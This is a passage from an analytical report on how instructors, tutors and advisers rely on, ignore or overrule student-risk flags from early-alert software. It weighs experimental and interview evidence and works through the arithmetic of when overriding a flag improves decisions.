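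The AI label made no clear difference for lenient scores. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, although a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between the two cases. Teachers were also further from the fair score on the lenient work, regardless of who they were told had graded it.

The label on a suggested score may matter less than the score itself. Even when the harsh score came from a colleague and teachers had a checklist, their scores were an average of 1.38 points from the fair score. No group graded the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of that difference the suggestion caused.

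The teachers rated the AI grader well below the human colleague, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, as saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". A survey that asks instructors whether they trust their college's flags may therefore be a poor guide to how they act on those flags.

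Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh score makes the AI seem competent, so teachers leave the score unchanged. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own score, so the ratings may partly be a way of justifying that score. The paper also reports that teachers considered the AI less able than the colleague whether the score was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its greater competence.

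The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. The ranges of uncertainty for some of the groups overlap, so these teachers may not be worse at checking AI.

A false alarm resembles the harsh score, since both judge a student too severely, and a missed student resembles the lenient one. If the result carried over, instructors would be slower to dismiss a false alarm from software than the same warning from a colleague. That inference comes from a rather different task, in which the Greek teachers could work out the right answer from a checklist and had to enter a score. Nobody can yet know whether a flagged student will fail, and an instructor can choose never to open the dashboard.

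### Tutors who stop looking

The share of Open University tutors who looked at the predictions fell from nearly all to a third, but not steadily. Olney and colleagues cite figures from Herodotou and colleagues showing that 33 per cent of 706 tutors looked at them in 2016–17 and 57 per cent of 300 did in 2017–18. The two groups differed, however. In 2017–18, for instance, science and technology tutors got access only if they attended an hour's online training, which probably left out some of the least interested.

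Tutors who did use the dashboard used it less as the course went on. Across eight of the longer modules that Olney and colleagues studied, tutors visited the dashboard about 58 times a week in the first 11 weeks, about 26 times a week in the middle of the course and 23 towards the end. Tutors said they looked early on to get to know a new group and see who was active. They therefore consulted the dashboard most when its predictions were based on the least information. Once the first assignment was in, tutors had their own evidence about each student and found the predictions largely unnecessary.

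Of the 30 tutors interviewed, 21 had opened the dashboard to confirm something they already believed or reassure themselves about it, and mostly checked a student's activity rather than the prediction. Seven said a prediction had prompted them to act or would do so, but only one could describe a prediction that had revealed a problem they didn't know about and, in the tutor's view, kept the student on the course. Twenty-six continued to use other sources, such as forum posts and previous study records.

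Checking a hunch in this way can resemble automation bias or algorithm aversion, but it is neither. A tutor who is already worried about a student and sees a red mark seems to follow the software, while one who isn't worried and ignores a red mark seems to reject it. Both keep their original opinion, so the flag can make them more confident but can't correct them.

Researchers at the Open University disagree about why tutors used the system so little. Herodotou and colleagues point to resistance to predictions, a lack of time for training, a lack of strong evidence that the system helped students, and contracts that did not require tutors to use the data. Olney and colleagues object that researchers who use the methods behind these explanations assume the technology is useful and look for the fault in the user. Olney and colleagues think tutors had sound reasons, because they could not see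 how the software reached a prediction, one model had to cover courses taught in very different ways, and simple lists of students already met most of their needs.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since a tutor is unlikely to give up unpaid time to learn a system she finds uninformative. But they imply different remedies. If Herodotou and colleagues are right, more training and clearer duties should increase use. If Olney and colleagues are right, requiring tutors to check the dashboard every week would increase visits but not necessarily improve decisions. The interviews support Olney and colleagues more, because 11 of the 30 tutors said the dashboard had contributed nothing to their support for students, even though these tutors had attended the training and agreed to take part.

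*Perceived benefits and barriers of a prototype early alert system* (Atif, Richards and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype Moodle plug-in at Macquarie University in Australia that calculated risk from logins, forum activity, assessments and marks. Instructors in charge of a course could decide how much each of these counted and set the thresholds, which would remove one of the Open University tutors' complaints.

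The study is a poor guide to how many instructors would use such a system. Atif and colleagues consulted nine staff in the first stage and 16 in the second, including some student support staff. They approached people who had shown interest or been suggested by senior colleagues, partly because these people seemed likely to agree to a semester-long trial. First-stage participants also had individual training and heard from the researchers about every four weeks, which is more help than most colleges could give all their instructors.

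People can also distrust the software before they have seen it make a mistake. Galici and colleagues showed 112 education researchers a deliberately basic mock-up that predicted only whether a student would pass or fail. About 73 per cent said they would not trust the predictions in their classroom, and 68 per cent would not rely on them as much as on a colleague's recommendation. The questionnaire had no neutral answer, so some indifferent respondents may have been counted as distrustful. About a fifth had never taught.

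The researchers then described a version that would warn users when the model might be confident but wrong. Seventy-nine per cent disagreed that this would make them trust the predictions less, which Galici and colleagues interpret as a gain in trust. But someone whose opinion had not changed would also have disagreed. The safer conclusion is that being open about likely errors did not put most people off. (A real version would be hard to build, because such errors are difficult to predict.)

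### When each failure is more likely

The studies suggest that how much instructors rely on a flag depends a great deal on their own knowledge of the student. The recommendation was most influential in the German experiment that gave instructors no marks or classwork. At the Open University, tutors had their own contact with students and used the predictions much less. This is a pattern across different settings, and no study has tested it by comparing instructors who know their students well with instructors who don't while keeping everything else the same.

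Whether the instructor has to respond probably also matters. Participants in the German and Greek experiments had to make a choice with the software's opinion in front of them, so it could influence them. An instructor who receives flags on a separate website can avoid that influence by not logging in. A college where few instructors use the dashboard could therefore still have a problem with automation bias among those who do.

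Visible mistakes encourage aversion to the software, and instructors will see many of them even if it works as intended. In the earlier example of a college with 1,000 students, 59 per cent of the flags were false alarms. If an instructor received a random selection of all the flags, there would be about a one in five chance that her first three were all wrong. She might then reasonably conclude that the software was useless, even though its flags were informative overall.

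Research on doctors suggests that people can give a prediction too little weight and also misuse it in other ways. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew, although the two overlapped.

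An instructor could easily count the same evidence twice. She notices that a student has not logged in for ten days, then sees a red flag and takes it as a second sign of trouble, although the software may have raised the flag because of that absence. Nobody seems to have tested whether instructors make this mistake. Showing them which records produced the flag would at least let them notice the overlap.

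### Blame and the safest choice

Instructors also have to consider how a decision could hurt them personally. Researchers have measured very little of this, so the table separates evidence from inference.

| Pressure | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | No direct measurement | Instructors leave flags open to protect themselves |
| Class size | No direct test | Instructors rely more on flags when they know students less well |
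| Unexplained scores | Tutors' and researchers' stated distrust | Explanations would change what instructors do with a flag |
| Alert volume | Fewer dashboard visits over time, for which tutors gave other reasons | Too many flags make instructors stop reading them |
| Insecure employment | No direct measurement | Instructors on short contracts overrule flags less |
| Recording a reason | No direct measurement | Extra steps discourage overrides |

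One argument is that instructors follow flags to avoid blame. If an instructor closes a flag and the student fails, the college has a record of her dismissing a warning. If she leaves the flag open and the student is fine, the student gets an unnecessary email, and hardly anyone will ask the instructor why.

The earlier threshold calculation can show how strong this pressure might be. Let p be the chance that the student fails, and suppose that being blamed for a failure is 50 times as bad for the instructor as being responsible for a needless message. Leaving the flag open is then safer for her whenever 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 2 per cent. The college in the earlier calculation would want her to close the flag at any risk below 20 per cent. If she thinks the student has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the college would want her to close the flag even though leaving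 it open is safer for her.

The number 50 is invented, and instructors may rarely be blamed, but expecting blame would be enough to affect their decisions. The calculation also leaves out the student, who is harmed most if a needless message worries or discourages her. The pressure might be weaker where a mistaken flag could do obvious damage, as at Dartmouth, because the student would have good reason to complain about whoever accepted it.

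Instructors might also avoid opening the dashboard for fear of blame. Software can record who opened it and when, which is how Olney and colleagues counted the tutors' visits. A tutor who saw a red mark and did nothing might have to explain why, while one who never logged in could say she didn't know. A college could remove that excuse by making checks compulsory, but this would also give instructors another reason to leave every flag open.

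The closest evidence comes from six of the Open University tutors, who valued the data as support in difficult conversations with students. One said it provided "some additional evidence to kind of throw at students" in a dispute. These comments show that some tutors think about how a record might protect them, but not that this would stop them from overruling a flag.

### Large classes, many flags and little time

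In a large class, an instructor has more flags to check and knows less about each student. Mai and colleagues therefore suggest, but did not test, that university teaching may resemble their first experiment more than teaching a small school class does. If so, the experiment would be more relevant to a lecture course than its school setting implies.

At the rates in the earlier example, the software flags 29 per cent of students. An instructor with 25 students would have about seven flags and could check them in just over half an hour, at five minutes each. An instructor with 300 students would have 87 flags, about 51 of them false alarms, and checking them all would take more than seven hours. She might accept them all or ignore them all, and either choice would reflect her workload rather than her opinion of the software.

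Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings when there are too many, especially if most turn out not to matter. It differs from algorithm aversion because a tired instructor may still believe the flags are useful. The fall in visits at the Open University looks like fatigue, but tutors mostly said they had got to know their students or preferred other methods. To separate these explanations, a college could randomly vary how many flags instructors receive and measure how carefully they check each one.

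Unexplained scores can lead instructors to distrust a flag or to accept it unchallenged. Open University tutors were generally unwilling to act on a prediction alone because they did not understand how the software had made it. But an instructor who can't see the reasons for a flag also can't show that they are wrong, so she may let it stand. The evidence for distrust is better than the evidence for acceptance, though it comes mainly from interviews and questionnaires.

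Insecure employment could make the fear of blame worse. An instructor whose contract ends in June may not want a dismissed warning on file when her department decides whether to renew the contract. She may also be paid only for teaching hours, so checking flags would be unpaid. The Open University interviews are not enough to tell whether insecure employment has these effects. The university's tutors usually work part-time, but only two of the 30 interviewed reported five years' service or less, and the interviewees were speaking anonymously about software rather than overruling a flag under their own names.

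Overruling a flag also takes more effort than agreeing with it, because an instructor who agrees usually doesn't have to record a reason. If each of the 51 false alarms took two minutes to close and explain, the instructor would need about an hour and 40 minutes, assuming she had permission to close them. The closure menus at East Tennessee State and Ramapo do not include "the flag was wrong" as a reason.

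Software can do some of this recording automatically. The Macquarie prototype logged every email that staff sent through it, so contacting a student created no extra paperwork. A button marked "this flag is wrong" would make disagreeing almost as easy. The college would not know from a click whether the cause was a gradebook error or a student working offline, but staff could ask about that later for a sample of the flags.

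## Whether overruling a flag improves decisions

An instructor who overrules a flag may be mistaken, so overruling improves decisions only if the correct overrides do more good than the mistaken ones do harm. A correct override saves an adviser a call and spares the student needless worry, but a mistaken one may mean that nobody contacts a student in difficulty.

### A rule for when to overrule

Outreach is worthwhile when the chance that the student needs it, times the benefit if she does, exceeds the cost:

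p × B > C

Whether outreach is worthwhile depends on the chance of a benefit, the size of that benefit, and the downsides, which include the adviser's time and any harm a mistaken message does. If the benefit is five times as large as the downsides, outreach is worthwhile when the chance is above 20 per cent. Below that, the instructor should overrule the flag.

In the earlier example of a system with 41 per cent precision, 120 of the 290 flagged students will leave and 170 will stay. If we assume for now that the students who will leave are the ones who need help, the odds that a flagged student needs help are 120 to 170, or 0.71.

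Now suppose an instructor has read a promising draft of a flagged student's final essay. Half of the flagged students who will stay have written such a draft, compared with a tenth of those who will leave. The flagged students with promising drafts therefore include 85 who will stay and 12 who will leave. The chance that this student will leave is only about 12 per cent, so the instructor should overrule the flag.

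Instructors who followed this rule would still be wrong about one student in eight. But if they closed all 97 flags, the college would save the cost of 97 contacts and lose the benefit of 12, which equals the cost of 60 contacts. The net saving would be the cost of 37 contacts.

The table shows how the chance falls as the instructor's evidence gets stronger. The last column is for the same system at a college where 40 per cent of students leave, which raises the precision to 73 per cent.

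| How much likelier the evidence is for a student who is fine | Chance of needing help, 41% precision | Chance of needing help, 73% precision |
|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 41% | 73% |
| Twice as likely | 26% | 57% |
| Three times | 19% | 47% |
| Five times | 12% | 35% |
| Ten times | 7% | 21% |

At the first college, evidence that is three times as likely for a student who is fine as for one who isn't justifies overruling the flag, but at the second, even evidence that is ten times as likely does not. To judge whether her evidence is strong enough, an instructor therefore needs to know roughly how often her college's flags are right or, better, the student's own risk score.

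The instructor can also misjudge the evidence. If she thinks the draft is five times as likely to come from a student who is fine as from a disengaged one, but it is only twice as likely, the chance that the student is disengaged is 26 per cent, and she should have let the outreach go ahead. She makes a similar mistake if she counts evidence the model has already used, such as a good quiz mark.

The same arithmetic applies to students without a flag, about 4 per cent of whom will leave in this example. To justify contacting one of them, the instructor needs evidence that is nearly six times as likely for a student in trouble as for one who is not. Hearing that the student has lost the job that pays her fees might well be strong enough.

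### Leaving is not the same as needing help

Most models predict whether a student will fail or leave, but the decision to contact a student should depend on how likely outreach is to help. One adviser's note at Georgia State describes a student who wanted to take 18 credits in the spring so as to reach 30 and transfer to Georgia Tech. Schechtman and colleagues, who analysed the university's advising records, found that other students also left for good opportunities elsewhere. Correctly predicting that such a student will leave is not in itself a reason to call, and a call might do more for a student who is certain to stay but barely passing.

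Many students who leave need something that a call cannot provide. Suppose calls would persuade only 12 of the 120 departing students to stay. A call would then have about a 4 per cent chance of changing the result for a flagged student, and about a one in 80 chance for each of the 97 students with good drafts. Calling all 97 could still be worthwhile if keeping one student is worth more than 80 calls, and a college that loses years of tuition fees when a student leaves may think it is.

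The better reason to overrule such a flag is that advisers have limited time. If an adviser can make only one more call this week, she should call a student with a 30 per cent chance of needing help rather than one with a 12 per cent chance. An email takes almost no staff time, so an instructor has less reason to stop one unless she thinks it would discourage the student.

### What advisers at Georgia State knew

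Under the rule, staff should override a flag only if they have information that the software lacks. Schechtman and colleagues looked for such information in Georgia State's part of the MAAPS trial, the only one of the eleven sites where graduation rose. Five advisers worked with the programme's students over four years, three at a time. They recorded 5,269 meetings, ticked what they did in each from a list of 20 actions, and wrote 1,888 comments.

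The researchers first defined an adviser's action as "expertly targeted" if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of a fact missing from the recorded data, and it helps because of that fact. In one real case, a student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser planned a schedule with classrooms close together. The same schedule would have done little for a student who could walk easily.

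The researchers used a statistical test to check whether advisers' actions are related to students' later results after accounting for the recorded data. They paired students who had nearly identical records when they enrolled, leaving out race because the university's alerts do not use it. They then swapped the advisers' actions within randomly chosen pairs and repeated this many times.

Suppose two students have the same high school grades and test scores, but an adviser helped only one of them develop a degree plan, and that student then got high grades. One such pair could be a coincidence. Researchers can test for this across many pairs by repeatedly swapping the advisers' actions between the matched students. If the real actions match the results better than nearly all the swapped versions do, the actions must reflect information missing from the records, or have affected the results,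 or both.

Five of the 20 actions passed the test, after the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run.

| Adviser's action | Result it predicted |
|---|---|
| Helped develop a degree plan | Higher grades that term |
| Asked the student to book an appointment | Lower grades that term |
| Advised a change to the schedule | Lower grades that term |
| Warned about progress towards the degree | Lower grades that term |
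| Recommended a schedule | Returning the next term |

Three of the actions predicted lower grades. Advisers may have been giving these warnings to students already in trouble, although bad advice would produce the same pattern. The advisers' comments support the first explanation. Advisers asked students to book appointments after learning, for instance, that one had no permanent home and another had stopped attending because they lacked textbooks.

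These five actions made up 5,615 of the 8,385 that the researchers analysed. On that basis, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two in three actions were plausibly targeted using knowledge the data lacked. That figure is probably too high. It counts every use of the five actions, including those where the adviser knew nothing special, and the test detects common actions more easily than rare ones. (It may also have missed some well-targeted rare actions, which would make the figure too low.)

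The test's definition of "recorded data" is also narrow. It covers students' records from enrolment but not the grades and credits they earned later, although Georgia State's alerts use grades. An adviser who reacted to a bad midterm would therefore seem to be using information unavailable to the software. Similarly, about two-thirds of the reasons advisers gave for asking a student to book an appointment concerned low engagement, most often that the student had not booked or had missed a meeting, which a booking system could easily record.

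Other explanations are harder to rule out. Students who ask for help with next term's schedule probably intend to return, so the schedule would predict their return even if the adviser added nothing. Schechtman and colleagues prove mathematically that no one can distinguish cases like this from real expertise using only data on actions and results. They therefore also relied on the advisers' comments, which mentioned health, money, family pressure and career plans.

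The study also did not observe any overrides, because the past risk scores were unavailable. Its records therefore don't show when an adviser disagreed with the software, or which was right. The results make it likely that a good adviser with about 150 students learns useful things that the software does not record. An instructor lecturing to 300 students may learn much less about each one.

### When teachers see the same data as the model

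A person might also judge a student better than the software by interpreting the same data more sensibly. Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Close are Predictive Models to Teachers in Detecting Learners at Risk?* with 60 university teachers recruited online. The teachers made more than 360 judgements about students on a real flipped course, each time estimating a student's chance of failing from charts of four indicators from the online work done before class. The researchers compared the teachers' estimates with those of a neural network trained on the same kind of data.

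The teachers and the model made similar predictions for students who failed but different ones for students who passed. False alarms occur among students who pass, so a second opinion could be most useful there. The teachers' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy than the model's confidence was to its own. An instructor's confidence that a flag is wrong may therefore deserve more weight than the model's equal confidence that it is right.

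The researchers chose students so that the model's confidence and accuracy varied. This was a good way to study disagreement, but the sample was not an ordinary class, so the results do not show how often teachers would judge better than the model in one. The teachers also judged from charts alone. An instructor who had taught a student for six weeks would have more information, but might also have formed prejudices.

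In the thesis *Characterizing Algorithmic Performance in Machine Learning for Education*, Galici (2024) found that gender and background did not help explain why models were sometimes confident but wrong about a student. This gives some reason to think an instructor's extra information matters. The instructor may know more useful facts about the student's circumstances, particularly early in a course, when the model has few marks to work with.

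### Admissions officers and arbitrary scores

The best experiment on how experts use scores in real decisions about students comes from admissions. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues worked with a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They built two similarly accurate models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10.

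The models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, or 73 per cent. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. This let them measure the effect of a higher score without giving anyone a score from a model they knew to be worse.

Among applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0 per cent of those whose lower score was shown. That difference could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the two scores did not consistently have larger effects. The admissions officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and they do not seem to have based their decisions on an arbitrary difference between models.

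Lee and colleagues say that the experiment rules out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But one point is a quarter of the low admission rate, so the experiment could have missed a fairly important effect. It also cannot show why the scores mattered so little. The officers may have ignored them, or they may have used them but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Finally, the experiment cannot show whether the decisions were good, because there is no agreed standard for whom a university should admit.

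The admissions officers reviewed every applicant, and no score automatically advanced or rejected anyone. With engagement flags, by contrast, a threshold usually determines which students' names staff see. If one model flags a student and an equally accurate one does not, that arbitrary difference may take effect before anyone has used their judgement. Careful staff can correct the false alarms on their list, but they are less likely to find the students the model missed, because those students are not on it.

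### The case against free overriding

If the instructors in the earlier example closed 97 flags at random, about 40 of those students would have needed help. The college would save the cost of 97 contacts but lose benefits worth the cost of 200, leaving it worse off by the cost of about 103. The well-informed instructors gained only 37 by the same measure, so informed overrides would have to outnumber careless ones by nearly three to one for overriding to help overall.

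A busy instructor might override flags carelessly, because closing them all is the fastest way to clear her list. Even conscientious instructors might disagree about whether to close a flag on the same student, whereas a model at least gives the same record the same score every time.

In a possible example from the Georgia State comments, two students wanted to put off a maths course. According to the adviser's notes, it was fine for one to withdraw and take the course in the summer, while the other was strongly encouraged to take it in the autumn. Schechtman and colleagues see this as good judgement, because the second student needed more credits and gave no clear reason for waiting. A sceptic could reply that people can usually find a reason for whatever they decided.

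Overrides can also favour some groups. Lee and colleagues describe Alex Albright's research on a Kentucky bail reform that gave judges a recommended default based on a risk score. Judges overrode the recommendation to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable White defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention.

An instructor could produce a similar gap without meaning to treat anyone unfairly. Suppose a class has 50 false alarms among students who live on campus and 50 among students who commute. She has spoken to 30 of these campus students but only 10 of the commuters, who have less time to stay and talk. If she closes the flags of the students she knows to be fine, 20 false alarms remain among campus students and 40 among commuters. Which group is worse off depends on what happens to flagged students.

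Research on algorithm aversion has found that people also discard good advice. Lee and colleagues describe judges in Virginia who used risk scores for sentencing. The judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores and relied on the scores less over time, and the expected gains in public safety did not appear.

Overriding too often would matter less if people chose the right cases. But Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. Schechtman and colleagues mention research with a similar conclusion, that people rely too much on an algorithm when their own information is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. The instructors who override flags may therefore not be the ones with the best reason to do so.

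### Why a ban would go too far

Other staff have made good use of the freedom to overrule software. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the screeners' judgement narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and White children were selected for investigation. According to Lee and colleagues, the gap was 9 per cent with the screeners and would have been 20 per cent with the algorithm alone.

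Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied overrides more directly, in child-welfare screening. They found that workers were less likely to follow the score they were shown when it was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the people in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, these workers could at least partly tell good advice from bad.

Discretion widened a racial gap among Kentucky's judges and narrowed one among Allegheny's screeners. A college cannot know in advance which effect its instructors' overrides will have. It can find out by comparing overrides across groups, but only if it allows overrides and records them.

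The consistency argument is also weaker than it looks, because equally accurate models often disagree about the same student. Even if a college forbids overrides, some of its decisions will still be arbitrary because they depend on which model it happened to buy.

The case against overriding a flag is strongest when an instructor has only a general impression that a student "seems fine", and much weaker when she knows a specific fact, such as an extension she granted or an assignment she has already received. Anyone can check such facts, and they would justify the same decision whoever knew them. A sensible compromise would let instructors stop outreach immediately because of such facts, but have them send general impressions to the adviser as a note.

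But colleges should not use the override to excuse a bad model. Lee and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that governments have repeatedly used human oversight to justify flawed systems without fixing them. If most of a college's flags are wrong, asking instructors to correct them one at a time puts the burden of the software's mistakes on the instructors.

### What a usable override might include

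The table compares six features that could make overriding more accurate or easier to check. None of the studies described here compared instructors with and without any of these features, so the evidence is indirect.

| Feature | Problem it addresses | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons shown with the flag | The instructor can't tell whether she knows something new | A survey of how people would react to warnings about likely errors | The reasons may be incomplete |
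| Reason code | The college can't learn why staff disagree | Georgia State's advisers recorded their actions from a list | A short menu leaves out unusual reasons |
| Expiry date | A student's situation changes after the override | Reasoning only | Staff may have to repeat the override |
| Outreach held for review | The message goes out before anyone can object | Tutors at Nottingham Trent could opt students out, but the trial did not test that step | Students who need help wait longer |
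| Audits by group | Overrides may favour some students | The studies of Kentucky and Allegheny County | Small groups give unreliable results |
| Feedback into the model | The same mistake keeps happening | The University of Montana planned to use advisers' forms this way | The model may learn staff errors |

Showing the reasons for a flag would help an instructor avoid counting the same evidence twice. The software could also show how certain the model is about each prediction. Galici's thesis advises extra caution before acting on uncertain predictions. The software could send students with uncertain predictions to the instructor for review first, though her list would be long if the model rated many predictions as uncertain.

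In the survey of education researchers mentioned earlier, 82 per cent thought warnings about likely errors would help them diagnose students' difficulties. About 62 per cent still would not rely on the predictions as much as on a colleague's recommendation. These opinions cannot show whether the warnings would lead to better overrides.

A reason code lets the instructor choose from a short list, such as "extension granted", "working offline", "gradebook error" or "planned transfer". The Georgia State comments suggest that the list would also need a free-text box for other reasons. Advisers recommended schedule changes because of students' workloads, scholarship rules, difficult courses and credits from elsewhere, and Schechtman and colleagues found a "long tail" of unusual reasons. But an instructor might use the box to record a health problem that a student mentioned in confidence. An option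 such as "personal circumstances, known to instructor" would avoid that.

An expiry date is useful because the facts behind an override can change. A student who was working offline in week four may have stopped working by week seven. The override could lapse after two weeks, or as soon as the student misses another deadline. If the reason for the override is an extension, the natural expiry date is the new deadline.

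Holding outreach for review gives the instructor time to use what she knows about the student. In Varadaraju and Vijayakumar's imagined early-alert system, advisers have 48 hours to contact a flagged student, so the college could let instructors object during the first 24 and still meet its target. If nobody objects, the message should go out automatically. Otherwise an instructor who never opens the dashboard would block help for her whole class.

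Somebody has to carry out the audits. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar's LEAGUE framework suggests that the institutional research office lead on fairness and teaching staff lead on whether the system is useful. Under the framework, a college would establish who approved a score, who can change the threshold and who is responsible when the system gets a student wrong. It would also check the model regularly, since accuracy can drift as students and courses change, and give students a way to contest mistaken alerts. These are sensible proposals, but Varadaraju and Vijayakumar acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework in practice.

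An audit of overrides should compare how often instructors close each group's flags and how many of the students whose flags were closed later fail. If instructors close 30 per cent of one group's flags and 10 per cent of another's, the difference may be fair, because the first group may have had more false alarms. But if, among students whose flags were closed, 5 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second later failed, instructors are too quick to close the second group's flags.

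### How a model can learn staff errors

Sending overrides back to the model usually improves it when they correct errors in the data, because next year's model will then train on a more accurate record.

Retraining the model with the override itself as the correct answer is much riskier. In the earlier example, well-informed instructors closed 97 flags and were wrong about 12 of them. If the college labels all 97 flags as false alarms, 12 of those labels will be wrong. Next year's model will then be less likely to flag students like those 12, so instructors will have fewer chances to notice the mistake.

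The errors may also follow a pattern. Suppose instructors tend to close the flags of students who often post in the course forum, because those students seem keen, but some of them are posting because they are lost. A model trained on the overrides will learn to treat frequent posting as a sign that a student is safe in every course, including those whose instructors knew better. It will then predict whether an instructor would worry about a student, although it is meant to predict whether the student will fail.

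The college can avoid part of this problem by training the model on what eventually happened to each student. It can still use the reason codes to learn which overrides to trust. Suppose 5 per cent of students fail after an "extension granted" override and 35 per cent after one marked "seems fine". The college could let "extension granted" stop the outreach and ask for an adviser's opinion when the reason is "seems fine".

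Even final results are an imperfect guide to whether an override was right, because overrides, like outreach, can change them. If a student fails after an override, a call might have helped her pass or made no difference.

A college could test overrides fairly by sending the outreach anyway to a random half of the students whose flags instructors had closed. If those students did no better than the other half, the overrides saved advisers' time without hurting students. This would be easier to defend than most experiments on support, because nobody would lose help they would otherwise have received. The college should exclude flags where the instructor had warned that contact could do harm.

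Such a test is difficult because it needs many students. If 12 per cent of the overridden students would leave without a call and 9 per cent with one, a college would need about 1,600 students in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Several colleges would probably have to run the test together. They would also need to keep the risk scores, which were missing from the Georgia State study. Schechtman and colleagues recommend that future trials record what the software showed, how advisers used it and what they did next. They also suggest assigning advisers to students at random, which would help separate the effect of the adviser's judgement from that of the software.
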